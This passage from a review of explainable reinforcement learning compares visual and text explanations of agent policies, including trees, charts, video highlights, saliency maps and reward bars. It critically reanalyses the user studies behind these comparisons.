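In both experiments, the advantage of pictures over text depended on whether people had a background in computing. Tambwekar and Gombolay found that, relative to the tree, the simplified text worked better for people with little computing experience than for people with more. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with the overall result. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, so if text suits beginners, the tree should not have done better overall.

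The word "relatively" explains this, because it allows the tree to be ahead in both groups, as long as its lead is smaller among beginners. In the appendix of the 2022 preprint, Tambwekar and colleagues report that the difference between the tree and the simplified text was 1.012 correct predictions more favourable to the text among people with low experience. How large the tree's lead is among beginners depends on which people its overall lead of 1.257 describes. The table shows the possibilities, assuming that the researchers compared the 46 people with the other 185.

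| If the lead of 1.257 describes … | Tree's lead among the 185 with no reported experience | Tree's lead among the 46 with some experience |
|---|---|---|
| people with experience | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| the average of all participants | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| people without experience | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The tree does better in every case, so the two findings are consistent. But if the first row is correct, the tree was hardly better than the text for most participants, and the main result comes from 46 people, or about a dozen per format.

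The researchers do not report how they coded experience or how each group performed, so it is unclear which row applies. The middle row is less likely because the preprint's statistical model of correct predictions had eight terms, the number needed for three formats, one each for earlier correct answers and experience, and three combinations of format and experience. In such a model, the estimate for a format describes only the people whose experience is coded as zero, which could be either group. Participants also rated their own experience on a four-point scale and may have judged themselves by different standards.

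VizXP's results can be split in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues report separate figures for people with a computer science background, and the figures for everyone else follow by subtraction:

| | VizXP | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 7, with computer science background | 5.40 | 4.34 |
| Correct answers out of 7, without | 5.40 | 5.17 |
| Corrected their plan, with computer science background | 79% | 59% |
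| Corrected their plan, without | 65% | 67% |

Nearly all of VizXP's advantage comes from people with a computer science background. Among the others, the VizXP and text groups were close on the questions and practically equal at correcting their plans. Kumar and colleagues suggest that some people without this background never properly understood the task and got through the first part only by testing their plans, which would hide the benefit of the display. That could explain the results for correcting plans, but not those for the questions, because among people given text, those without the background answered better than those with it.

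Programmers' ability to read trees and code could explain some of the comments on the driving policy, but not the VizXP results. The driving policy's if–else statements often confused people with little programming experience, and one participant called them "functionally useless" for the task. In VizXP, people with and without a computer science background did equally well with the pictures and differed only with the text. With 29 computer scientists in one group and 41 in the other, this difference may be due to chance.

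Even so, the pattern matters for PolicyExplainer, because all ten students who compared it with long text studied computer science. They may have been the readers most likely to do better with a picture, and a study with other people might have found a smaller difference.

Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that designers should adapt explanations to the individual, as does *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023). Choosing a format for each person is difficult. Asking people whether they learn better from pictures or words does not seem to help, since self-reported learning style had no significant influence on predictions or ratings in the driving experiment. Letting people pick their favourite is risky, because they may rate a text as more useful than the tree that would have helped them more. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a 2024 study by Silva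 and colleagues in which people inappropriately followed an assistant's advice less often when it took both their preferences and performance into account than when it adapted to their preferences alone.

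## Which visual form suits which question and reader

People's favourite format may not be the one that helps them most, so a designer could start from the question they need to answer. In *Cognitive Fit*, Vessey and Galletta (1991) concluded that designers of software for managers should study the managers' tasks rather than try to satisfy their individual wishes, which would have little effect on how quickly or how well the managers solved problems. On this view, a picture of a policy can take less effort than a text or a different kind of picture for one question, and more for another.

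### Cognitive fit

Vessey developed cognitive fit theory because experiments comparing graphs with tables kept producing contradictory results. The theory assumes that people solve a problem using a mental representation, which they build from both the display and the task. Graphs suit spatial tasks, such as spotting a trend, and tables suit symbolic tasks, such as finding an exact amount. When the display matches the task, there is "no need to transform the mental representation" (Vessey, quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*). Otherwise, the person has to do extra work to convert one kind of information into the other.

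Vessey and Galletta tested this with a year of bank deposits and withdrawals, which *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces as a graph and as a table. The graph suits someone who wants to know when withdrawals came closest to deposits, and the table suits someone who wants the amount withdrawn in April. Padilla and colleagues reviewed research from several fields and report, as a general finding, that displays with a better cognitive fit lead to faster and more effective decisions.

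Applied to policies, the theory suggests different forms for different questions:

| Question | What the reader needs | A form that fits | A form that needs conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent take this action? | A condition or a consequence | A short sentence, or one labelled branch of a tree | A video of the action |
| In what order do the tasks happen? | A sequence | A chart in which time runs from left to right | A separate graph for each agent |
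| Which of two agents is better? | A difference | Both agents in the same situation | A separate summary of each agent |

These are predictions, and people can disagree about how to classify a question under the theory. "Why did the taxi go south?" has a symbolic answer if the reason is the passenger's location and a spatial one if the reason is a wall. A researcher who classifies the question only after seeing which format worked better can make the theory fit any result. Kale (2025), in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, also warns against applying results from one decision to another, because people reading the same kind of chart may have different options and stakes.

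### A chart against an animation

The second question in the table matters most when several agents work together. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) explains the policy of a rescue team with one flying robot and two ground robots. Rescuing the victim takes the flying robot and one ground robot, removing an obstacle takes both ground robots, and any robot can put out the fire. Even a simplified version of this policy has 63 states and 577 transitions.

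The program summarises the policy by finding the most probable run from start to finish. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If each step with probability p gets the length −log p, these lengths add up where the probabilities multiply, so the most probable run is the shortest path, and a standard route-finding algorithm can find it. The program then keeps only the moments at which robots complete a task. In the example, a run of eight states becomes a chart with three columns:

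| Robot | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | Rescue victim | | Fight fire |
| Ground 1 | | Remove obstacle | |
| Ground 2 | Rescue victim | Remove obstacle | |

In the chart, two robots with the same task in the same column are cooperating. An animation of the run also shows this, but only for a moment. A viewer who wants to know which robots removed the obstacle has to notice both ground robots at the right time and remember them after the picture has changed. Keeping earlier frames in working memory adds extraneous load, whereas Larkin and Simon saw diagrams as an external memory. The problem grows with the size of the team. For one team of five robots, the run has 24 states but the chart has only four columns.

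Boggess and colleagues compared charts with animations in a study of 116 people, who each answered two questions using each form. A typical question was which robots were required to remove an obstacle. People averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with the charts and 0.9 with the animations, as the researchers had hypothesized.

The published test has 462 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it treated the 464 answers as if each came from a different person. This overstates the certainty, but the difference is large enough to remain clear after a correction. With 116 pairs of scores and the published standard deviations, a paired test would give a t of about 9.7 even if the paired scores were related in the least favourable way.

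The second hypothesis, that people would rate the charts higher, was only partly supported. Of seven ratings, only completeness differed significantly, in favour of the charts. For understanding, reliability and trust, the charts' average was no higher than the animation's. People therefore felt they understood the robots about as well with the animation as with the charts, even though they got half as many answers right with it.

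Boggess and colleagues suggest that watching an animation takes longer than glancing at a chart, but they don't report times or workload. The question about the obstacle also suited the chart, which lists who did what with whom. Only the animation could have answered a question about which way the flying robot goes around a wall. So the experiment supports charts for questions about order and cooperation, as cognitive fit theory predicts, but not for every question about a team.

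The same participants also compared two text explanations, one of which left out irrelevant conditions and included which robots had to cooperate. With that text, they averaged 5.2 correct answers out of 6, up from 2.3 with the other, and all seven ratings were significantly higher. In percentage points, improving a text's content raised scores about as much as replacing the animation with a chart.

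### Robots that decide separately

A chart with fixed columns works if one policy controls the whole team. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) covers robots that each follow their own policy and see only nearby squares. Without a shared clock, the order of two robots' tasks may be unknown.

The program records the known order of tasks in a Hasse diagram. An arrow from one task to another means that the first comes before the second, and two tasks with no path between them can come in either order. For example, if robot 1 fights a fire, robot 2 checks the stairs, and they then rescue a victim together, the diagram has arrows from the fire and the stairs to the rescue, but none between the fire and the stairs.

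The researchers compared their summary with a more familiar form, a graph for each robot, placed side by side, with the robot's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. Readers have to work out from several graphs whether the robots cooperate, and the highlighting can mislead them. Suppose two robots begin as follows (the figures are invented):

| Share of runs | Robot 1 starts with | Robot 2 starts with |
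|---|---|---|
| 40% | Stairs | Fire |
| 30% | Fire | Fire |
| 30% | Fire | Stairs |

Robot 1 starts with the fire in 60% of runs and robot 2 in 70%, so both graphs highlight the fire. A reader would conclude that the robots usually fight it together, although they do so in only 30% of runs.

Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summary and 3.1 with the side-by-side graphs (p ≤ .01). Response times were similar. Again, participants rated the summary significantly higher only for completeness (p ≤ .04), even though they learned their scores before rating each form. The researchers suggest that people liked the familiar flowchart layout of the graphs. They also describe comparing graphs as cognitively demanding, which is plausible, but they did not measure workload.

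To make the Hasse diagram easier to interpret, Boggess and colleagues converted it into a table of robots and tasks and a written list of rules about task order. Participants in this experiment saw only this version, which showed the three most frequent plans and the likelihood of each. The table and written rules thus worked better than pictures for answering questions such as whether one task must always come before another.

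### Choosing moments for a video

Charts of completed tasks are of little use for an agent whose skill lies in its movements, such as one that dodges ghosts in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. A video can show these movements, but a full recording is long and mostly uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed a program that selects the important moments, much as an editor would for a football match. It calculates the importance of a state from the agent's Q-values:

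I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over all actions a, so a state is important if its best action is worth much more than its worst. *I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where staying on the road would mean a long detour. The program ran 50 games, kept the five most important moments that were far enough apart, and showed each in a 40-step clip so viewers could see what led up to it and what followed.

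The formula can't distinguish between states in the taxi problem. In the square south of Red, the best action is the move north, with a Q-value of 10. The worst is an illegal Pickup or Putdown, which loses 10 points and changes nothing, so its Q-value is 0 and the importance of the state is 10. Every other state also allows an illegal action with the same penalty, and no action is worse, so all 500 states have an importance of exactly 10. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may not make sense when there are many actions, because an agent never considers the worst one. They add that a badly trained agent may misjudge which states matter.

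The formula worked better for Ms. Pac-Man. Forty people watched summaries of pairs of agents with different amounts of training and chose which agent should play for them, with a small bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of a game, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would choose correctly 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

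The first clips were especially misleading when the best agent was paired with the worst, perhaps because the best one took more risks early on. HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over random clips for only one of the three pairs of agents. For that pair, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary can't tell what it leaves out.

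Important moments can also resemble each other, so viewers may learn little more from five clips than from one. A second version of the program compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. In an experiment with 48 people, this version increased the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2 for the two agents hardest to tell apart, but made no significant difference for the other pairs.

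All these summaries had the same number of clips of the same length, so the experiments show that viewers can learn more from the same amount of video, but they don't show that viewers find it less tiring. A video is also not necessarily the best summary of such an agent. In Pierson's *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, 232 people answered questions about Ms. Pac-Man agents with a video summary, an explanation built from data about the agent's games, or both. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers, but which explanation helped more depended on the context.

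### Showing two policies side by side

Separate summaries are an indirect way to compare agents. Two good agents may do the same thing in all of their most important moments, so a viewer sees no difference. Amir and Amir suggested showing situations where the agents act differently, and *I Don't Think So* does this by summarising the disagreements between two policies.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) applied it to an old and a new version of one agent. The agent moved around a grid, where it earned points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and every step. Participants corrected its moves in five rounds. After each round, the program proposed a new policy that matched the corrections better but could still be worse overall.

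One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the update. The comparison used the board they had just corrected, a random board, or a board where the two policies' scores differed most, which the researchers call "salient contrast".

| Type of update and question | Same board | Salient contrast |
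|---|---|---|
| Improvement: correct about the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Harmful update: correct about 18 boards overall | 42.0% | 72.7% |

All the demonstrations used the same visual form, so the difference came from which situation was shown. The same board shows people whether their correction worked there, and salient contrast shows whether the new policy is better in general. When an update was harmful overall, people who saw the same board did worse than chance, presumably because they had watched the update succeed in the one place they had corrected. Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly, averaging 4.98 for the same board and 4.90 for salient contrast.

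The analysis of 280 people seems to count each round as an independent observation. In one comparison of groups of 73 and 62 people, the reported U is 24,771, but with one observation per person it could not exceed 73 × 62 = 4,526. The p-values are therefore probably too small, though a gap of 31 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. A more serious, practical objection is that the program picked the most revealing board with the same scoring rule that defined the correct answer. Designers who have a scoring rule they trust can simply compare the two scores. If they don't have one, the program may pick the wrong board. Solomon and colleagues concede that their way of choosing demonstrations may not work in other environments.

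### Letting the reader choose

Interaction is best treated as a separate variable because a designer can add it to a chart, a video or a text. A full picture of the taxi's policy takes 20 grids, but in an interactive display, a reader who knows which case they want can select the passenger's location and the destination and look at only one grid. Someone searching for a single odd arrow would have to open 10.5 grids on average, making a new selection each time. They also have to learn the controls. *Summarizing agent strategies*, a paper on *strategy summarization*, similarly argues that a ready-made summary saves users the effort of specifying many queries themselves.

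To isolate the effect of interaction, Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, kept the amount of material constant. In their experiment, 24 people learned the policies of three simulated robots. For each robot, they could see 25 examples of what it does in a given state. A program chose the examples in the "direct" condition, participants set up the situations themselves in the "custom" condition, and they divided the 25 examples between the two methods in the "hybrid" condition. They then predicted the robot's action in 20 situations and ranked its goals.

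The method had no significant effect on predictions (p = .17) or on the ranking of goals (p = .22), but it did affect how participants rated the learning experience (p = .049). 92% of participants considered the custom examples important. Average prediction scores were higher with the hybrid method than with the direct method for every robot. The gap was largest for a robot that sorts recycling, at 90% against 68%. But each person used a different method for each robot, so only eight people learned about the recycling robot with each method.

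The program also chose examples with different algorithms in the direct and hybrid conditions, so the comparison with the direct condition does not isolate the effect of interactivity. The hybrid and custom conditions used the same interface and had similar results, which suggests that people can choose useful examples about as well as the program could, at least for small tasks and after a researcher has shown them the interface.

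Qian and Unhelkar state in their abstract that interactive teaching can reduce the time people need to understand an agent, but their results include no times or measure of workload. Thinking up 25 situations could therefore have taken more or less effort than watching 25 ready-made ones. One participant remarked that someone could easily run through the program's examples without paying attention. If so, interaction may add useful effort.

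Evidence on understanding is somewhat better outside this field. *Exploring the effects of interactive dialogue* (2022), a study of an online symptom checker for anxiety, found that people who received explanations interactively understood the assessment better, both by their own account and on an objective measure. However, a symptom checker gives one assessment, while a policy covers many situations and the reader has to choose among them.

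### What the reader brings

Visualisation literacy is the ability to get information out of charts and diagrams. Much of it is knowing conventions. In a Hasse diagram, for example, two tasks with no path between them have no fixed order, but a newcomer might think that they happen at the same time, or that the higher one comes first. Such a reader could do better with a list of rules, even for a question about order that should suit a diagram. Cognitive fit therefore depends on the reader as well as on the display and the task. Padilla and colleagues likewise report that a viewer's knowledge can interact with the effects of a visual encoding. Even people who know the conventions may read a chart in different ways. Kale cites work in which users had different strategies and sometimes switched between them.

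How much explanation readers need also depends on their knowledge of the agent's world. Participants in Qian and Unhelkar's experiment found a recycling robot fairly intuitive, although its problem has about 80,000 states. Many had the most trouble with a robot that moves around a room, a problem with only 400 states. The researchers think this is because the second robot behaves in unexpected ways, such as driving backwards. In this experiment, the size of the policy was a poor guide to which robot needed more explanation.

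Because of the expertise reversal effect, a colour key or a sentence beside each branch can help a beginner but get in an expert's way. However, a reader can be an expert in one respect and a beginner in another. The HIV researchers who tried PolicyExplainer knew the disease well but were new to its charts, while an engineer might read the charts easily but need the medical measurements explained. The advantage that pictures had among people with a computing background fits this account but doesn't demonstrate expertise reversal. To demonstrate it, a study would have to show that the same guidance helps one group and hinders the other.

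Readers' needs also change as they use a display. A supervisor who needs the colour key on the first day may find it in the way a month later, so a design that always shows the key will eventually add to their effort. Hiding the key by default would make the display harder for newcomers to read. A key that users can close and reopen would serve both, though it adds one more control.

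## When visual explanations add effort or mislead

Sceptics of visual explanations argue that many are hard to read, particularly when a display shows several at once. They also argue that an easily read picture can still give people a false idea of the agent, which is more dangerous for someone deciding whether to rely on that agent. The best evidence on reading difficulty comes from an experiment that measured workload.

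### Two kinds of picture in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of picture on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. The journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds the workload results.

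The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each of 14 decision points, it has to attack an object in one of the quadrants. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when friends or the tank are damaged. The tank's health carries over from one map to the next, so attacking a large fort can earn more points but shorten the tank's life.

One of the pictures was a bar chart based on reward decomposition, a method that splits each Q-value according to where the reward comes from:

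Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c stands for a type of reward, and the sum covers all types. For the taxi one square south of Red, with a passenger there who wants to go to Blue, the parts are as follows:

| Action | Steps | Illegal pickup | Delivery | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | −10 | 0 | +20 | 10 |
| West | −11 | 0 | +20 | 9 |
| East | −12 | 0 | +20 | 8 |
| Pickup | −10 | −10 | +20 | 0 |

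The parts show that east is worth less than north because going east takes two extra steps to earn the same delivery reward. The strategy game had six types of reward and four possible targets, so the chart had 24 bars.

The other picture was a set of five saliency maps, which showed how much the agent's estimates depended on each object's health, size and other properties. To make the size map, for example, the program turned a large object into a small one and recorded how much the Q-value changed. A larger change made the object brighter on the map. The researchers told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

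Each group of 30 to 32 participants saw the maps, the bars, both or neither. At each decision point, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and explained why. They saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it only after answering, so their predictions could draw only on explanations of earlier decisions. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each later one.

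At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave up to 25 points for each of four basic facts: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer details and deducted a few for errors.

People who saw both pictures scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = .005), by about 23 points according to the published analysis of variance. Neither picture on its own led to a significant improvement over no explanation. The researchers do not report that the combination was significantly better than the bars alone, so these results do not show that people need both. The bars made a significant difference when the researchers compared everyone who saw them with everyone who did not (p = .012). The same comparison for the saliency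 maps was not significant (p = .086).

The bars also helped some people notice a flaw in the agent. Its estimates included large losses for damaging friends, although it never seemed to attack a friend when it had another option. It had learned these estimates during training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random. Only eight people described this flaw, and all of them had seen the bars.

### The cost of seeing both

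Participants filled in the NASA-TLX once, after all 14 decisions. People who saw the bars, with or without the maps, rated mental demand about half a standard deviation higher than people who saw only the maps (p = .007). Some of the extra demand may have been useful effort (germane load), since people with the bars also described the agent better, but the questionnaire can't separate that from the effort of reading 24 bars.

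Anderson and colleagues concluded that showing the maps and bars together imposed a disproportionately high load. They tested this for time pressure by adding the increases for the maps alone and the bars alone to the average rating without explanations. People who saw both reported significantly more time pressure than this sum (p = .015).

That test overstates the certainty because it treats the sum as a known number, when it is estimated from the averages of three other groups. If ratings varied about equally in all four groups, accounting for the uncertainty in those averages would roughly double the standard error, and the result would no longer be significant. The recorded times are more convincing. At every decision point, people with both pictures took longer than the corresponding sum of times. They also hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

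Even so, the pictures may not have interfered with each other. People with both maps and bars could look at four rows of saliency maps, while people with only the maps had one. The calculation assumes that both groups looked at only one row. The extra time may come from the extra maps, from having to connect maps and bars in different parts of the screen (the split-attention effect), or from both.

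The combination also seemed to make some predictions worse. At three of the 14 decision points, people with both pictures were the least accurate and people without explanations were the most accurate. At one of these points, someone without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with both pictures considered the tank's own health, which objects were enemies and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong quadrant.

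Information overload is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not test these differences for significance. With four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times by chance. At another decision point, everyone who saw only the bars answered incorrectly, while some people who saw both pictures found the answer by combining them.

The experiment shows that pictures can require considerable effort, but it did not include a text explanation, so we can't tell whether a written account of the same 24 values would have required less. Reading 24 numbers in a paragraph would probably have required more.

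### Making a saliency map

A picture that takes little effort to read can still mislead. Most people understand at once that a bright area on a saliency map is important, but what "important" means depends on how the program made the map.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a common method for agents that play video games. A program blurs a small patch of the screen, gives the altered image to the agent's neural network, and measures how much the output changes. It repeats this for patches all over the screen. The altered image is

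I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

where I is the original image and A is a blurred copy. M is a mask that is close to 1 in the middle of the patch and falls to 0 further away, so that only the patch looks blurred. The saliency of the patch is then

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

In this formula, π(I) is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible actions. S is half the sum of the squared changes in these scores. Suppose the agent can move its paddle left, leave it where it is or move it right (the figures are invented):

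| Image | Left | Stay | Right | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | |
| Ball blurred | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| Corner brick blurred | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| Points display blurred | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.50 |

On this map, the points display is the brightest area and the corner brick is almost dark. But blurring the display raises all three scores by the same amount. The probability of each action depends only on the differences between scores, so the display has no effect on what the agent does. Blurring the ball changes the preferred move from left to right, yet the ball looks less than half as important as the display.

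*Explain Your Move* (2019) proposes a method for this kind of problem that focuses on how a change affects the action the map is meant to explain and discounts effects on other actions. The paper reports that these maps were easier to interpret than earlier ones, based on human studies with chess positions and other tests.

Programs also differ in how they hide part of the image. The four methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) include covering patches, blurring them and applying random masks. A reader who sees only the finished map cannot tell how much of the pattern comes from this choice.

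### Testing claims about what an agent has learned

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 11 papers and found that researchers had used saliency maps as evidence for 46 claims about agents. In all 46, the researchers treated bright areas as a sign of what the agent focused on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

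Some of the claims could not be tested. One stated that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong. To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues suggest stating which objects are bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result. A researcher can then change the game and check whether the map and the behaviour change as expected. This method changes the game's internal state, and the game then draws the new screen, whereas blurring creates images that the game would never produce.

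They tested three claims about agents they had trained on two Atari games. The first concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good players open a "tunnel" at one side of the wall and send the ball through it to hit the bricks from above. The map was bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should be about as bright around a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. But when the researchers shifted or mirrored the bricks, the bright pattern did not move with the tunnel, even when they moved the ball and paddle as well.

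The second claim was about Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less in each case, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent's play, but it did not show how, because it looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly.

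The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become brighter as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. The researchers had formed this impression effortlessly by watching the maps, but it was wrong. In 1,000 recorded frames, brightness and distance were at most weakly related, and the direction of the relationship differed between the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, this had no significant effect on the brightness of any of them.

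These tests cover one type of agent in two games, so they don't show how often claims of this kind are false. The Breakout result is also consistent with an agent that had learned to aim at tunnels in only one part of the wall. Such an agent would still surprise someone who had concluded from the map that it understood tunnels in general.

Saliency maps can still help people find errors. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers added "hint pixels" to a game, and an agent learned to rely on them instead of the game. Maps that were bright only at the hints helped people without AI expertise identify the faulty agent. Viewers needed to know only where the agent got its information, which a saliency map can show.

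Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses and testing them in other ways. The maps have remained popular. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 32 works that use them and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the blurring method to an inner layer of the network as a diagnostic tool, which is closer to what Atrey and colleagues recommend than explaining an agent to the public would be.

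*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes an agent that chooses what to highlight by predicting what an observer would infer. In a simulated tunnel, it mostly highlighted obstacles and the areas where it earned rewards. It left out other areas because highlighting them would have suggested a different policy. Choosing highlights this way could prevent some false conclusions, but the agent's output would no longer necessarily depend on the highlighted areas. The results are preliminary and come from a simulated observer, so they don't show how people would interpret the highlights.

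### Saliency maps and reward bars in user studies

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help ordinary viewers understand videos of an agent. They compared three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards, including one rewarded only for eating power pills.

The 133 participants watched short video summaries with or without a green saliency overlay. Some summaries showed randomly chosen moments, and others moments selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, the program that looks for states where the choice of action matters most. Participants identified the objects that mattered to each agent, described its strategy and chose which of two agents should play for them.

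The choice of moments mattered more than the overlay, which had no significant effect on any of these tasks. Still, written descriptions of strategies tended to be best when people saw selected moments with the overlay, and the overlay may have helped people who saw random moments choose the better agent. With about 33 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Participants' comments suggest why the overlay did not help more. Most people did not mention it when they justified their answers. One wrote that they did not know whether an agent that "looked" around the board was better than one that concentrated on a small area. Everyone who saw the overlay had passed a quiz about saliency maps, so they presumably knew what the green meant, but they still had to work out what it implied about the agent's future behaviour. The researchers also think viewers found it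 hard to follow moving highlights, even though the study reduced the number of highlights and let people pause the video.

Reward decomposition did better in a later study with a similar design. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon and colleagues (2022) combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS video summaries and asked people to identify what agents had learned to prioritise. The bars helped considerably, while the summaries helped only in certain situations.

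Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars did better than saliency maps because they show values that the agent learned in training and uses to make decisions. A saliency map is reconstructed afterwards and may not match the agent's reasons. The task probably mattered too. Someone who wants to know an agent's priorities can read them directly from bars labelled with types of reward, as cognitive fit theory would predict. But Anderson and colleagues could not establish that the bars helped in the tank experiment, where people predicted the next action.

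Bars can also mislead when they accurately show an agent's estimates. The tank's bars showed the agent's estimates that it would damage its friends, but those estimates were wrong. People had to realise this to understand the agent, and anyone who took the bars as a forecast would have been misled.

Images can also improve understanding without satisfying the people who see them. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested counterfactual images, which show what the screen would have to look like for the agent to choose a different action. Its new method helped people understand agents' strategies significantly better than an older method or no images did. But people who saw no images were significantly more satisfied than people who received one of the two kinds of images.

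### False clusters

Some displays draw each state as a dot and place similar states close together so that viewers can look for clusters. In the HIV problem that PolicyExplainer used, each state has six measurements, so projecting the states onto a two-dimensional picture has to distort some of the distances between them.

Suppose, for example, that the taxi's square and the destination stay the same, and the passenger can be at any of the four stops or in the taxi. A common coding uses five yes-or-no features, one for each place. Any two of the five states then differ in exactly two features, so all five are equally far apart. On a flat surface, no more than three points can be equally far apart. Even if the program draws the five states as a regular pentagon, some pairs will be about 1.6 times as far apart as others. A viewer might conclude that the agent treats Red and Green as similar,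 when they are neighbours only because a flat plot can't keep all five states equally far apart.

Many projection programs add their own distortions. t-SNE, a popular method, is designed to keep close neighbours together and gives much less weight to large distances, so the size of the gap between two clusters may mean little. Changing a setting can also split one cluster into several. None of the user studies described so far tested whether people misread such pictures of a policy. Designers can check a cluster by comparing the original features of its states, and can let viewers do the same by clicking on a dot.

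### Missing ordinary behaviour

A video summary can mislead even if every clip in it is genuine. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 20 are important, and makes a mistake in 10 of those 20 but nowhere else. A summary of the important steps would show mistakes in half of them, although the agent makes mistakes in only 1% of all its steps. A summary can also hide a flaw, such as StackBot's habit of carrying only one box, which might never appear because leaving a box behind wastes a little time and may not count as important.

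*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) acknowledges that highlight summaries can't cover everything an agent does. In its user study, people watched highlights of agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. The researchers suspect that participants already had ideas about how a normal player behaves, and that this led some to misjudge the agents' ability.

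A summary could include a few randomly chosen clips or state how often the selected situations occur. Either addition would give the viewer a more accurate impression but would take more effort to process.

### Measuring false confidence

These examples show how a picture could give people false confidence, but they don't show that it does. To measure false confidence, researchers have to compare how sure people are with how often they are right. Suppose two groups each predict 60% of an agent's actions correctly, but one is 60% sure of its predictions on average and the other is 80% sure. Both groups understand the agent equally well, but the second is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

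In the Frogger study, participants were least confident when the summary included one highlight of every type. This could be a disadvantage, or a sensible response to seeing more varied behaviour. To tell which, we would need to know how confident participants were when they were wrong, and an average confidence rating doesn't show that.

The driving experiment by Tambwekar and Gombolay comes closer to a direct test because its score deducts points for confident mistakes. The drawn tree still did better on that score than the simplified text, so overconfidence did not cancel out its advantage. In the first HIGHLIGHTS experiment, people with the better summaries chose more accurately for one pair of agents without becoming more confident. Neither result supports the idea that pictures generally create false confidence.

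Other results suggest that some visual explanations do mislead people. In a study by Boggess and colleagues, people who watched animations of robots answered only half as many questions correctly as people who saw charts, but thought they understood about as well. In the 2025 experiment by Solomon and colleagues, people who saw a demonstration on the board they had just corrected did worse than chance at recognising harmful updates. The first study compared one visual form with another and the second compared one demonstration with another, so neither shows that text would have been less misleading.

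### Text can be wrong too

Defenders of visual explanations can reply that text misleads people in the same ways. A sentence that starts with "because" sounds like a complete reason, even when it isn't.

The test that Atrey and colleagues applied to saliency maps also works on the taxi's short explanation in State 31, "I go south because the passenger is waiting at Yellow." If the passenger's location is the reason, moving the passenger should change the action. The table assumes, as before, that the taxi goes south whenever no other move is better.

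| Passenger waits at | Taxi's move from the same square |
|---|---|
| Yellow | South |
| Blue | South |
| Green | South |
| Red | West |

Moving the passenger changes the action in only one of three cases. The taxi goes south even for Green, in the top right corner, because a wall blocks the direct route. A reader who concludes from the sentence that the taxi would act differently if the passenger were elsewhere will usually be wrong. The reconstructed PolicyExplainer drawing causes a similar error. Its rule covers only passengers at Yellow and Blue, so a reader who assumes the rule is complete will predict the wrong action for Green.

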